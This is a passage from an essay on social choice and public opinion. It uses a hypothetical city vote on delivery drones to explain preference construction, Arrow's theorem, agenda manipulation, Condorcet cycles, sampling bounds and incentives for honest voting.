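This works only if people's errors are almost independent of one another. If the errors of any two residents have a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because many of them saw the same news report, a million answers are only about as informative as 100 independent ones. The standard error is then 5 percentage points, instead of the 0.05 points it would be if the errors were independent.

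The errors must also balance. Suppose 45% of residents want a ban and 55% want drones, but a confusing ballot leads 5% of the first group and 20% of the second to tap the wrong box. Even if voters make these mistakes independently, the ban wins with about 54% of the vote, and adding more voters would make that wrong result more certain.

Zaller and Feldman accept a version of the cancellation argument. They say that if 55% of Americans approve of a president in a poll, the public's considerations are on balance favourable, although a somewhat different 55% would approve next time. On this view the poll measures something real, but that does not settle the drone vote, because the balance is 48% under one question and 56% under the other.

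Page and Shapiro relied on questions that pollsters had repeated in identical words over many years. When the wording stays the same, changes in the level of support are informative even if the level itself is not. If support for drones on the city's app falls from 56% to 49% on the same question, something other than the wording has probably changed. But the council needs to know whether a majority supports drones, and that depends on the level.

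Even changes in support can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a drone crashes in a playground. Residents who already knew that drones could crash now think of that risk first, so support falls that evening and recovers over the next two weeks as the memory fades. A continuous vote would track what residents were thinking about each day, which may change much faster than what they would want on reflection.

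The city could show both wordings at random and average the results, giving 52%. This would stop the council from picking the more convenient question. But Zaller and Feldman regard randomising the order of questions as a patch on the traditional view, and the same criticism applies here. Somebody still chose the two wordings, and adding a third might bring the average below half.

### Honest reports that change with the question

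The pivot mechanism, which charges people for changing a decision, has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the shopkeeper valued a landing pad at $30, the engineer at $20 and the nurse at −$40, so the city built it. Suppose the engineer answers $20 when the question describes faster deliveries and $5 when it asks what she would give up each month to have the pad.

| Engineer's answer | Total value | Decision | Engineer pays | Nurse pays |
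|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | +$10 | build | $10 | $0 |
| $5 | −$5 | do not build | $0 | $35 |

The shopkeeper's payment also falls from $20 to nothing. The nurse, who would have lived beside the pad without compensation, instead pays $35 to keep it away, even though nobody has lied. The mechanism gives the engineer no reason to lie about what the pad is worth to her, but it doesn't help her decide whether that is $20 or $5. If she answers $20 and later finds that the pad is worth only $5 to her, she has paid $10 for it, and the street has a project whose total value to its residents is negative.

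Incentive compatibility protects the city against people who hide their preferences. But when people don't have settled preferences, whoever drafts the question can still change the outcome, even if everyone answers honestly.

### What people bring to the question

People bring some existing preferences to a new issue. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, agree that people often construct preferences but think that researchers have overstated the point. They suspect that laboratory studies exaggerate it because researchers tend to design them to produce surprising effects. A child who has never tasted chocolate or broccoli may already like sweet things, and will probably prefer the chocolate after trying both. Similarly, the nurse cared about quiet long before anyone proposed delivery drones.

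They take up a formula from Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson that combines the two models:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θg(x, S)

Here x is an option and S is the set of available options. v(x) is the value a person places on x regardless of the other options, g(x, S) is how much the other options add to or subtract from that value, and θ is the weight on that effect. If θ is zero, the person has a fixed preference.

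Suppose a resident values the ban at 8 and limits at 6, so she picks the ban when offered only those two. When the council adds free permission, limits become the compromise, and people often favour a middle option. In this example, that effect adds 3 points, multiplied by θ, to her value for limits and nothing to the others. If θ is 0.5, limits rise to 7.5 and she still picks the ban, but if θ is 1, they rise to 9 and she switches, even though she has no interest in free permission.

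The practical question is how large θ is for a particular issue. It should be lower for Sunday shopping than for drones, though this doesn't follow from the formula alone. Kivetz and colleagues admit that researchers still find it hard to test whether a lasting disposition or the immediate context produced a given choice. They also warn that a preference may look stable because people keep constructing it in the same circumstances. If the city's app shows the same screen every day for a month, steady support for limits could mean that residents have made up their minds, or only that the same screen keeps prompting the same answer.

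In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller maintains that the core of his model is sound but says his book neglected opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes. Some of these opinions may not show up in polls until events bring them out. Residents who show little interest in a question about altitude limits may be furious when a camera passes their bedroom window. A council would misjudge these residents if it took their first answers for indifference or thought a well-chosen slogan could win them over.

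### Whether practice uncovers a preference

The most serious challenge to the constructive view is the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott put forward in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It accepts that first answers are unreliable, but holds that people have stable preferences and need practice and feedback to find out what they are. Newcomers to a task act impulsively and look only a short way ahead. With repeated choices and real incentives, they come to choose consistently, and eventually they also take into account that other people are acting rationally.

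In 1979 Plott and David Grether ran experiments meant to discredit the psychologists' findings on preference reversals as applied to economics. They listed 13 criticisms and possible flaws, and one of their precautions was to have economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals remained. Slovic reports that later researchers eliminated them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

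The penalties exploit the contradiction. Suppose someone prefers the safer gamble to the long shot but values the long shot at $7 and the safer gamble at $4. An experimenter sells her the long shot for $7, lets her swap it for the safer gamble, and buys that back for $4. She has lost $3 and holds nothing. After a few rounds, most people would reconsider their prices.

A one-off vote on a new issue offers little of this. The resident votes once, or changes her vote a few times without living under any of the policies. Her vote almost never decides the result, so she could not trace any harm to herself back to a careless answer. If the city permits drones, she will learn what that is like only after the decision, over the next year, and she will not learn what the ban would have been like.

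The city could give residents some practice by running trial flights in several districts, or by passing a rule that expires after a year and then voting again. They would then know how loud a drone is at six in the morning, and their later answers would deserve more weight than their first ones. Plott's hypothesis therefore supports trials and repeat votes more than it supports collecting a million opinions in the week the issue appears.

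There is also some doubt about whether a trader who stops contradicting herself in the market experiments has discovered a value she always had or has settled on one to avoid losing money. To tell these apart, one would have to train similar people with different starting prices and see whether they arrive at the same value. If the starting price has a lasting effect, practice has made them consistent without revealing a value they already had. Kivetz and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that a temporary effect of context may influence how a person's more stable preferences develop.

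### Building a preference well or badly

A preference can be constructed without being arbitrary, and some preferences are constructed better than others. Slovic, Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that designers of surveys that ask people to put a price on wetlands or clean air should work "not as archaeologists" but as architects, who help people build a value they can defend.

They recommended breaking the decision into parts. A resident would consider noise, safety, speed and cost separately, decide how much of one she would give up for another, and then see which policy best fits her answers. She might also answer both the "allow" and the "forbid" question. If she supports drones on one and opposes them on the other, the app could show her the conflict and let her resolve it. She had no preference when she started, but the council has more reason to follow the one she forms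 this way than an answer she gave by tapping the first box.

Thinking more about a question does not guarantee a better answer, though. Zaller and Feldman asked some respondents to talk through the main phrases of a question before answering it. They expected this to bring more considerations to mind and make the answers more reliable, but the answers were no more stable a month later. This may be because explaining a view favours reasons that are easy to put into words over equally important feelings that are harder to express. A difference between the two versions of the questionnaire also makes the comparison uncertain.

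Helping somebody build a preference also gives the helper power over it. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's work on patients deciding about treatment. A doctor who thinks she is only informing a patient may be shaping his choice without noticing. MacLean thought doctors should shape choices consciously and avoid dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for doing so. A council, or a company that supplies the voting app, would have the same influence over a million people and would usually have a stake in the result.

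Careful construction may not lead to a single answer either. Slovic allows that different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have arrived at them thoughtfully. A resident who starts by thinking about her sleep might reason her way to the ban, but if she had started with her household budget, she might have settled on limits. She could defend either ranking to her neighbours, and she had no earlier preference to show which one the city should count.

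## The view that no collective preference exists apart from the voting rule

Suppose every resident of the city has a settled ranking of the three drone policies and reports it honestly. On the third view, the city still has no preference until somebody picks a rule for combining the rankings, and a different rule could produce a different preference.

### Nine voters and three winners

A committee of nine residents ranks the policies as follows:

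| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ban | limits | free |
| 3 | free | limits | ban |
| 2 | limits | free | ban |

The committee could use plurality rule or head-to-head votes, as before. It could also use instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice. Or it could use the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third.

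| Rule | Ban | Limits | Free | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (votes) | 4 | 2 | 3 | ban |
| Instant runoff (votes in the final round) | 4 | out | 5 | free |
| Head-to-head (contests won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | limits |
| Borda count (points) | 8 | 11 | 8 | limits |

In the head-to-head votes, limits beat the ban 5 to 4 and free permission 6 to 3, and free permission beats the ban 5 to 4. There is no cycle, and the voters' rankings are honest and unchanged, yet each of the three policies wins under at least one well-known rule.

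Head-to-head voting and the Borda count agree here, but they can also disagree, so the conflict does not come only from plurality and instant runoff. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example, applied here to drones. Four of seven voters rank the ban first, limits second and free permission last; two rank limits first, free permission second and the ban last; and one ranks free permission first, limits second and the ban last. The ban wins every head-to-head vote by 4 to 3, but limits beat it under the Borda count by 9 points to 8. Head-to-head voting gives the majority its first choice, while the Borda count also gives some weight to the three voters who rank the ban last. The seven rankings are not enough to determine which rule is fairer.

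Newer software also has to use some rule, and some online platforms use one that favours "bridging" statements, which appeal to groups that usually disagree. Revel and Pénigaud describe a version that ranks statements by their support in the less favourable group. In their example, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, and 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. The second ranks as more bridging because its lower figure is 30% rather than 10%. If the two groups are the same size, however, 45% of people approve of the first statement and 32.5% of the second, so a simple count would pick the first.

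### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any rule for ranking the options could meet five conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
3. If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
4. The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
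5. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference automatically becomes the collective one.

He proved that with at least three options and at least two voters, no rule meets all five conditions. Head-to-head majority voting meets all but the second. Most other familiar rules fail the fourth, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the Borda count, for example, the nine voters give the ban and free permission 8 points each. If one of the ban's four supporters moves free permission from third place to second, free permission rises to 9 points and overtakes the ban, although no voter has changed which of the two they prefer.

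One proof of the theorem uses decisive groups. A group is decisive if the city ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the group does, whatever the other residents want. The whole population is decisive by the third condition, and a dictator is a decisive group of one. The proof shows that any rule meeting the first four conditions must have a dictator.

First, a group that can prevail on one pair of options against everyone else can prevail on all of them. Suppose a group can get the ban ranked above limits even when everyone outside it prefers limits. Let its members rank the ban first, limits second and free permission last. Let everyone else put limits first and order the other two however they like. The city ranks the ban above limits because the group prevails, and limits above free permission because everyone prefers limits. To avoid a cycle, it must also rank the ban above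 free permission. By the fourth condition, only people's views on those two options can affect this result. The outsiders could hold any view on them, so the group can get the ban ranked above free permission whatever the outsiders prefer. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

Next, take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts. The two parts and the rest of the city can then have the same rankings as the nurse, the shopkeeper and the engineer in the earlier majority cycle:

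| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A of the group | ban | limits | free |
| Part B of the group | limits | free | ban |
| Everyone else | free | ban | limits |

Both parts prefer limits to free permission, so the city must too. If the city ranks the ban above free permission, part A has prevailed against everyone else, so part A is decisive. If it doesn't, it ranks free permission at least as high as the ban. Since it ranks limits above free permission, it must also rank limits above the ban. Only part B prefers limits to the ban, so part B is decisive. In either case a smaller group is decisive, and the argument repeats with that group. If each round halves the group, it takes at most 20 rounds to get from a city of a million to a single resident.

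Arrow's theorem means that every voting rule without a dictator breaks at least one of the other conditions for some set of rankings, so the city has to decide which condition matters least.

The economist James Buchanan criticised the second condition for treating a group as if it were a rational individual. Arrow replied that without it, a group's choice could depend on the path the group took to reach it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relaxing the condition gains little. Allan Gibbard showed that if the city's strict preferences must still be transitive but its ties need not be, the remaining rules give every member of some group of residents a veto. If that group includes everybody, one dissenting resident can force a tie between any two policies.

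Amartya Sen concluded instead that rankings contain too little information for good collective decisions. If the four voters who want the ban each care twice as much as each of the other five, a count weighted by how much each voter cares favours the ban over limits by 8 to 5. A rule that counts strength of feeling falls outside Arrow's framework, but somebody must decide how to measure it and compare it between people, and that decision becomes part of the rule.

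### Who sets the order of the votes

When majorities form a cycle, the order of voting can determine the winner. The nurse, the shopkeeper and the engineer could vote on two policies and then vote between the winner and the third. If they start with the ban against limits, the ban wins and then loses to free permission, the engineer's favourite. Each of the three can get their favourite by keeping it out of the first vote.

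The others can counter this if they anticipate it. Free permission is the nurse's last choice. If she votes for limits in the first round, limits win that vote and then beat free permission. By misreporting her preference, she gets her second choice instead of her third.

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that whoever sets the agenda can have far more power when a policy has several dimensions. Suppose three councillors must agree on the number of flights a day over each street and a fee per flight. North wants 15 flights and a 5-cent fee, South wants 27 flights and 5 cents, and East wants 15 flights and 17 cents. Each votes for whichever proposal is closer to their ideal, with one flight counting as much as one cent. The table shows how far each proposal is from each councillor's ideal.

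| Proposal | North | South | East | Who votes for it over the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 flights, 9 cents | 5.7 | 8.9 | 8.9 | starting point |
| 19 flights, 2 cents | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.5 | North and South |
| 29 flights, 13 cents | 16.1 | 8.2 | 14.6 | South and East |
| 2 flights, 13 cents | 15.3 | 26.2 | 13.6 | North and East |

Three majority votes have taken the council from a compromise to a policy that all three councillors like less. McKelvey proved that an agenda-setter can find a series of majority votes that leads from any proposal to any other, unless the voters' ideals happen to be arranged so that one proposal beats or ties with every other.

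The result assumes that people vote each time for whichever proposal is closer to what they want, without thinking ahead, and that the agenda-setter knows everyone's preferences and controls which proposals come to a vote. If anyone could bring back the original proposal after the third vote, it would win unanimously. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, quoted in *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding 2006), describe such results as facts about aggregation rules rather than about how people behave.

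Even so, McKelvey's theorem matters for new issues because nobody has settled which dimensions they involve. If the council were voting only on the number of flights, 15 would beat any other number and the agenda-setter could do little to change the result. Adding the fee removes that stability. Someone could then bring up cameras, jobs or nesting birds, and each new dimension could split an existing majority. The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for this sort of manoeuvre. He thought that skilled politicians on the losing side could win by introducing an issue that divided their opponents.

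### Riker against the will of the people

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), Riker used these results to attack what he called populism, the idea that government policy should carry out the will of the people. He argued that different fair rules can give different results from the same preferences, and that no independent measure shows which result is right. Even if everyone agreed on a rule, he argued, people could manipulate the vote by setting the agenda or voting insincerely, so nobody could be sure that the result reflected what voters really wanted. Riker therefore called the results of voting arbitrary and meaningless. As Dowding explains, he meant that they could not be read as the people's true preferences, not that they were random.

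Riker still supported a more modest, liberal version of democracy, in which elections let voters remove bad officials and the fear of removal restrains those in power. On this view, the drone app might help residents see whom to vote out, but its running total would not be the "evolving will of the people" that Krier hopes policy could follow.

Gerry Mackie, a political theorist who had earlier led a forestry workers' cooperative movement, thought this view bore no relation to the politics he had seen. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), he recalls someone who knew a great deal about China telling him that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship because Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless. The inference is poor even if Riker is right, because the failure of voting to reveal a single popular will gives a dictator no better claim to know it.

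Mackie mainly replies that real majority cycles are rare and that Riker misread his historical cases, which include the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 proposal to keep slavery out of land taken from Mexico, and the election of Abraham Lincoln in 1860. According to Dowding, Mackie examined the dozen or so published examples of agenda manipulation and argued in each case that the manipulation either had not happened or had very weak evidence behind it. Mackie also argues that Riker contradicts himself by documenting manipulation while claiming that nobody can tell what voters want, because a politician can manipulate an agenda only with a good idea of what people prefer.

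Dowding considers this historical work the best part of the book, but notes that Mackie passed over a good counterexample. In the 1970s Charles Plott and Michael Levine steered a flying club's decision about which planes to buy by designing the agenda. Dowding thinks the case shows how much manipulation depends on one side knowing more than the other. Residents facing a new issue often know less than the companies and officials who drafted the options, because those groups have studied it for longer. Ingham (2013) is harsher than Dowding and says Mackie greatly overstates his case against Riker's premise. Ingham still rejects Riker's conclusion, because he thinks the paradoxes cause more trouble for systems that give ordinary citizens a limited role, including Riker's own, than for those that involve them more.

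If cycles and manipulation are rare, the second part of Riker's case is much weaker, but the first part still stands. In the nine-voter example there is no cycle and no manipulation, yet the voting rules still produce different results.

Mackie responds by defending the Borda count and rejecting the condition it violates, which is that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. In his example, everyone at a reception must be served the same drink, chosen from six. Five guests from a business school rank beer first and coffee second, while four teetotal theologians rank coffee first and beer last. A majority prefers beer, but the Borda count chooses coffee by 40 points to 25 because its points reflect how low the theologians rank beer.

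Dowding replies by adding wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business guests rank all four just below beer, and the theologians rank them below everything else. Beer now wins by 61 points to 56, although no guest has changed their mind about beer and coffee. The theologians could make coffee win again by falsely ranking beer below the other alcoholic drinks. The Borda count measures how strongly a voter prefers one option to another by how many options the voter ranks between them, so whoever writes the list can affect the result. A drone company could influence the city's vote in the same way by adding several versions of free permission to the ballot.

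Riker's own alternative has a similar problem, because voting somebody out also requires a rule. Suppose the nine voters' rankings were of candidates for mayor, and the first candidate were the incumbent. Plurality would keep the incumbent in office even though five of the nine would prefer either rival. Mackie thinks Riker's liberal democracy fails because arbitrary results cannot discipline officials. Dowding answers that liberal democracy only needs bad officials to tend to lose more often than good ones, which is possible even if some results are unfair.

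With only two options, most of these problems disappear. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every set of votes, treats voters equally, treats both options equally, and never moves against a change in votes, with one changed vote enough to break a tie. The city could therefore ask for a yes or no, but the result would depend as much on which two options were on the ballot as on the votes. Among the nine voters, free permission would beat the ban but lose to limits.

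If a vote is suspect because its result depends on the procedure, market prices are suspect for the same reason. Dowding points out that someone who buys beer instead of champagne reveals a preference only within her budget and among the goods on sale. The bargains that Krier's agents reach would also depend on who starts with which rights and how much money.

### When opinions lie on a single line

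The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that single-peaked preferences, which fit along one line, cannot form a majority cycle. He also showed that with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option head to head. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are lined up by their favourites.

The nine voters meet this condition on a line from the ban through limits to free permission. Four favour the ban, two favour limits and three favour free permission. The median voter, who is fifth from either end, favours limits. Limits beat the ban by five votes to four, with the support of the median voter and the four voters on the permissive side. They beat free permission by six votes to three, with the support of the median voter, the four voters on the stricter side and the other voter who favours limits. The same reasoning works for any odd number of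 voters, because the median voter and everyone on one side always form a majority.

No such line fits the preferences of the nurse, the shopkeeper and the engineer. Morreau (2025) makes this point about the general cycle in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. With three options and strict rankings, a person with single-peaked preferences cannot rank the middle option last. Each of the three policies is some resident's last choice, so whichever policy goes in the middle, one resident's preferences are not single-peaked.

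Black's theorem and Osborne's finding about honest reports are good reasons to choose the Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked. But the nine voters' preferences are single-peaked, and plurality still picks the ban while instant runoff picks free permission. The seven voters in Revel and Pénigaud's example also have single-peaked preferences, and the median voter's favourite is the ban, which three of the seven like least. The theorem identifies an option that can win every head-to-head vote, but the city must still decide whether it wants a rule that chooses that option.

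The condition is also harder to rely on when an issue is new. Before residents have discussed drones, some may be thinking mainly about noise and others about privacy or jobs. Whether public discussion brings their preferences closer to a single line is an empirical question. If a survey's only question is how strict the rules should be, their preferences could appear to fit on one line even if they don't.

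### A compass for decisions

Revel and Pénigaud take a milder position than Riker. They agree that the collective will is indeterminate, partly because different voting rules give different results and partly because what people say they want depends on how and where they are asked. But they think some representations of it are more reasonable than others. A reasonable representation responds to real changes in people's preferences, offers an interpretation people can use to understand themselves as a group, and can be wrong.

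For example, it would be misleading to report that the nine voters want a ban, because five of them rank it last. It would be better to report that limits beat both alternatives head to head, that nobody ranks limits last, and that the ban has the most first choices. These facts follow from the rankings, stay true whichever rule the city adopts, and would tell the council much more than the name of one winner.

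Revel and Pénigaud propose software called AI Reflectors, which would invite people to think through an issue in their own words and then summarise where participants agree and disagree. They want these summaries to guide a society, but reject using them to make binding decisions.

One of their reasons is that people can consent to a procedure only if they understand it. In an ordinary vote, everyone can see that each ballot counts once. When a language model condenses a million written comments, nobody can easily check whether it gave them equal weight. Voters also cannot hold a model accountable for its decisions as they can an elected official, and people may stop challenging a system they believe knows better than they do.

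The case against binding use is strongest when software writes the summary or predicts the views of people who did not answer. It is weaker when a program adds up Borda points by a published formula, because anyone with the ballots can check the result.

The main objection to their position is that somebody must decide. The city will either allow drones or not by a certain date, and doing nothing also leaves some policy in force. If the summary only informs the decision, the council still has to vote, and the result depends on a rule and an agenda as much as in any other vote. Revel and Pénigaud raise this objection themselves, asking why a more sensitive instrument shouldn't replace voting if voting represents the collective will only imperfectly. They defend voting for its legitimacy rather than its accuracy, because people can understand a vote, contest it and hold someone responsible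 for what follows.

That is a fair reason to leave the final decision to a vote, but it doesn't guarantee that the summary will remain advisory. If a council follows the summary every time, the summary is binding in practice, and residents would find it harder to challenge than an official rule. Whoever chooses what goes into the summary could also influence the decision without answering for it.

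The city can reduce this problem by choosing its rule before anyone votes. This would stop officials from choosing the rule that gives them the result they want, though the result would still not be the single will of the people. The timing matters more in a continuous vote, because the council can watch the rankings arrive. If the city splits like the nine voters and the council has not fixed the rule by the last evening, the council can pick any of the three policies by choosing how to count.

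## Whether large numbers make aggregation easier

If the committee of nine grew to nine million people in the same proportions, the voting rules would still pick three different winners. These rules depend on the share of voters who hold each preference, so adding voters doesn't make them agree. Other difficulties do depend on the number of voters, usually written n. As n grows, measuring opinion takes less effort from each person, and each voter gains less by lying but also has less reason to think before answering.

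### How many people to ask

The city doesn't need a million answers to learn what share of residents wants a ban. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how far a random sample is likely to stray from the population it comes from. Suppose k randomly chosen residents answer yes or no. If p is the true share of yes answers in the city and p̂ is the share in the sample, then

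P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²)

The left side is the chance that the sample misses the true share by ε or more. To come within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the city sets ε to 0.01 and the right side to 0.05. Rearranging gives 2kε² = ln 40 ≈ 3.69, so k is 3.69 ÷ 0.0002, or about 18,400. The approximation pollsters normally use gives about 9,600. Hoeffding's figure is higher because his inequality holds for every sample size and every true share.

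The formula does not include population size, so a sample of 18,400 people is enough for a city of a million or a country of 100 million. If the authorities polled a new random sample every day, they would contact each person about once every 54 days in the city and about once every 15 years in the country. They could therefore follow opinion continuously while asking each person to take part only occasionally.

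This works only if the people who answer are a random selection. Suppose 300,000 of the million residents use the voting app, and 60% of them want a ban, compared with 45% of everyone else. Support across the city is 49.5%, but the app shows 60%. A random sample of just 23 people would typically be about as accurate. If the city and the app's user base both grew a hundredfold, the app would still be no more accurate than that sample, because the error comes from who takes part. Random invitations have the same weakness if most people ignore them and those who reply are the ones most bothered by noise.

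Close races need larger samples. If 50.2% of residents favour drones, the city must measure support to within 0.2 points to know which side is ahead, and the formula gives a sample of 461,000 people. At 50.1% it gives 1.8 million, which is more than the city's population. A formula that accounted for the city's size would give a smaller sample, but still a large part of the population. Local results also require many people, since one-point accuracy in each of 50 districts takes about 922,000 in total.

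A long list of options makes aggregation harder than a large population does. With 1,000 proposals, there are 499,500 head-to-head contests. Dividing the 5% risk of error among all of them raises the required sample only to about 84,000, but each person would have to answer 499,500 questions. If nobody answers more than 20, the city needs about two billion respondents, unless it can assume that answers about some pairs help predict answers about others.

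Even perfectly measured head-to-head results can omit important information. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations, adapted here to the drone example. In the first, all six rankings of the three policies are equally common. In the second, half the residents rank the ban first, limits second and free permission last, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every head-to-head vote is a 50–50 tie in both populations, but a third of the first population ranks limits last, while nobody in the second does. A council looking for a compromise would want to know which population it governs, but it couldn't find out from any number of paired comparisons.

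Asking residents to pick their favourite of all three policies would separate the two cases, because a third of the first population would choose limits and nobody in the second would. Ouaguenouni and colleagues show that several standard measures of division need answers about sets of three options. Answers about pairs are enough if preferences are single-peaked, but the city cannot assume that on a new issue. The paper also proposes two ways of collecting the extra information, which trade off the number of participants against the work each must do.

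### Cycles in a large electorate

If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a majority cycle, or 5.6%. Adding more random voters makes a cycle slightly more likely.

The reason lies in how an option's head-to-head results are related. A resident who ranks limits first supports it against both rivals, and one who ranks it last supports neither contest. Only a resident who ranks it in the middle splits her support. With random rankings, a voter's two answers about limits therefore match two-thirds of the time, which gives them a correlation of 1/3. In a very large electorate, the chance that limits win both contests approaches

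1/4 + arcsin(1/3) ÷ 2π ≈ 0.304

The same is true of the ban and of free permission. At most one option can win both its contests, so the chance that some option does is three times this, or 91.2%. The chance that there is no Condorcet winner is therefore 8.8%. It rises to 17.5% with four options, 25% with five and 49% with ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

These percentages depend on rankings being perfectly balanced. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) notes that such calculations require an assumption about how likely each ballot is. In a million random votes, a margin typically differs from its expected value by about 1,000. If each resident has a 51% chance of preferring limits to each rival, the expected margins are 20,000, so limits are practically certain to be the Condorcet winner. But a slight tilt can also produce a cycle.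 Suppose 54% of residents hold the rankings of the nurse, the shopkeeper and the engineer in equal numbers, and the rest divide evenly among the other three rankings. The whole city will almost certainly have no Condorcet winner, although a committee of nine drawn from it might well have one by luck.

Large numbers therefore make the result reflect the underlying pattern of opinion more reliably, whether or not that pattern contains a cycle. Only real ballots can show how common such patterns are. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

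| Ballots | Contests | Average options | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States elections | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 0.4% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 1.3% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 26.4% |

The averages for the online polls cover only those that had a Condorcet winner. If voters ranked five options at random, a quarter of contests would have no Condorcet winner, so voters in public elections do not rank at random. These figures support Mackie's claim that cycles are rare.

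The online polls are less reassuring, though their small size explains part of the difference. If ten voters are equally likely to prefer either of two options, they tie about 25% of the time, and a tie can prevent an option from being a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. Ties are very rare in a large electorate. The polls also cover unusual subjects and longer lists of options, so the table does not isolate the effect of electorate size. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found large differences between subjects. One option beat every other in 86% of contests across its varied collection, but in only 37% of those that ranked cities.

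The public elections are weak evidence about a first vote on delivery drones. Candidates usually belong to parties that voters can place from left to right, but proposals about drones have no such established order. A platform that lets residents add proposals would also have more options than most elections.

Where cycles did occur in large elections, they depended on very few votes. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters had moved Arab above Worlobah, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. The instant runoff elected Worlobah, whereas the method Todd and Volić propose picks Arab, whose only defeat was the narrowest of the three.

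### The falling power of one vote

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on dishonest voting holds for a million voters as well as for three, but a single ballot changes the result less often as the number of voters grows.

If each of n other residents is equally likely to vote for either option, the chance that they tie and leave one person to decide is about √(2/πn). This is 0.08 with 100 voters and 0.0008 with a million. If each resident instead has a 51% chance of choosing limits over the ban, the chance of a tie among a million is about 1 in 10^90. But nobody knows the city's leaning that precisely. A resident who thinks support could equally well be anywhere between 45% and 55% should put her chance of deciding a vote among a million at about 1 in 100,000, and doubling the population would halve that chance.

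*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) defines a standard for honest reporting based on the fact that each participant's influence shrinks as the population grows. A mechanism meets the standard if people who treat its prices as beyond their control do best by telling the truth. The "prices" can also be statistics that play a similar role, such as the score needed for a school place. *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022) states the standard formally. For any distribution of other people's reports in which every type of report has a positive probability, and any small gain ε, nobody can expect to gain more than ε by misreporting once the number of participants, n, is large enough.

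An auction of morning flight permits meets the standard if every winner pays the highest losing bid, but not if winners pay whatever they bid. Under the first rule, a company that wants five permits could bid less than the fifth is worth to it, lose that permit, and bring down the price of the other four. Among thousands of bidders, though, one company can hardly move the price, so underbidding no longer helps. Under the second rule, each company gains by bidding less than a permit is worth to it, however many rivals it has.

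The standard is weaker than ordinary strategy-proofness because it allows small gains from lying that vanish as n grows. It is also based on a lie's average result over the reports that other people might make, so lying may still help in some cases. Azevedo and Budish place it between two older standards, one that applies to every possible set of reports separately and one that applies only to a single distribution of reports, which everyone is assumed to know.

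A guarantee that people can gain only a little by lying means less in voting than in a market. A bidder in a large auction still gets her own permit, so her report matters to her even when it does not affect the price. A voter in a large election changes hardly anything, whether she lies or is honest. If her favourite has no chance, she may reason that her vote matters only when the other two options tie, and vote for the better of those two. She loses nothing by this, so she may do it even though the large electorate leaves her very little to gain.

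*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) objects that all such large-market guarantees limit the incentive to lie for each person separately, then assume that everyone is content with an approximately best strategy. If even a small fraction of people misreport, the outcome may change a good deal. For example, if limits would win a vote by one percentage point, 2% of residents could reverse the result by lying, although none of them could do it alone. The paper proposes a stricter standard under which, in a large market, honesty is very likely to be the best strategy for every participant at once.

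Organised groups may find manipulation easier as the electorate grows. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein in 2007, and Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer in 2008, found that for many voting rules the critical group size is about √n, where n is the number of voters, if votes are random and no option is favoured. A group much smaller than √n can rarely change the result, while a much larger one usually can. With a million voters, √n is 1,000 people, or 0.1% of the electorate, and with 100 million it is 10,000 people, or 0.01%. If one option has a clear lead, the group must be large enough to overcome it, and the share of voters this takes does not fall as the electorate grows.

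The effort that manipulation takes also protects some voting rules. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) notes that manipulating an instant runoff takes a lot of thought, which tends to encourage sincere voting. This protection might not last, because agents like those Krier imagines could do that thinking for their owners.

### Less reason to think

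The small chance of deciding the vote also gives residents little reason to study the question. The economist Anthony Downs described this as rational ignorance in 1957. Suppose the right drone policy is worth $500 to a resident. If her chance of deciding the vote is 0.0008, spending the hour it takes to read the noise report is worth at most 40 cents to her. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is worth at most half a cent.

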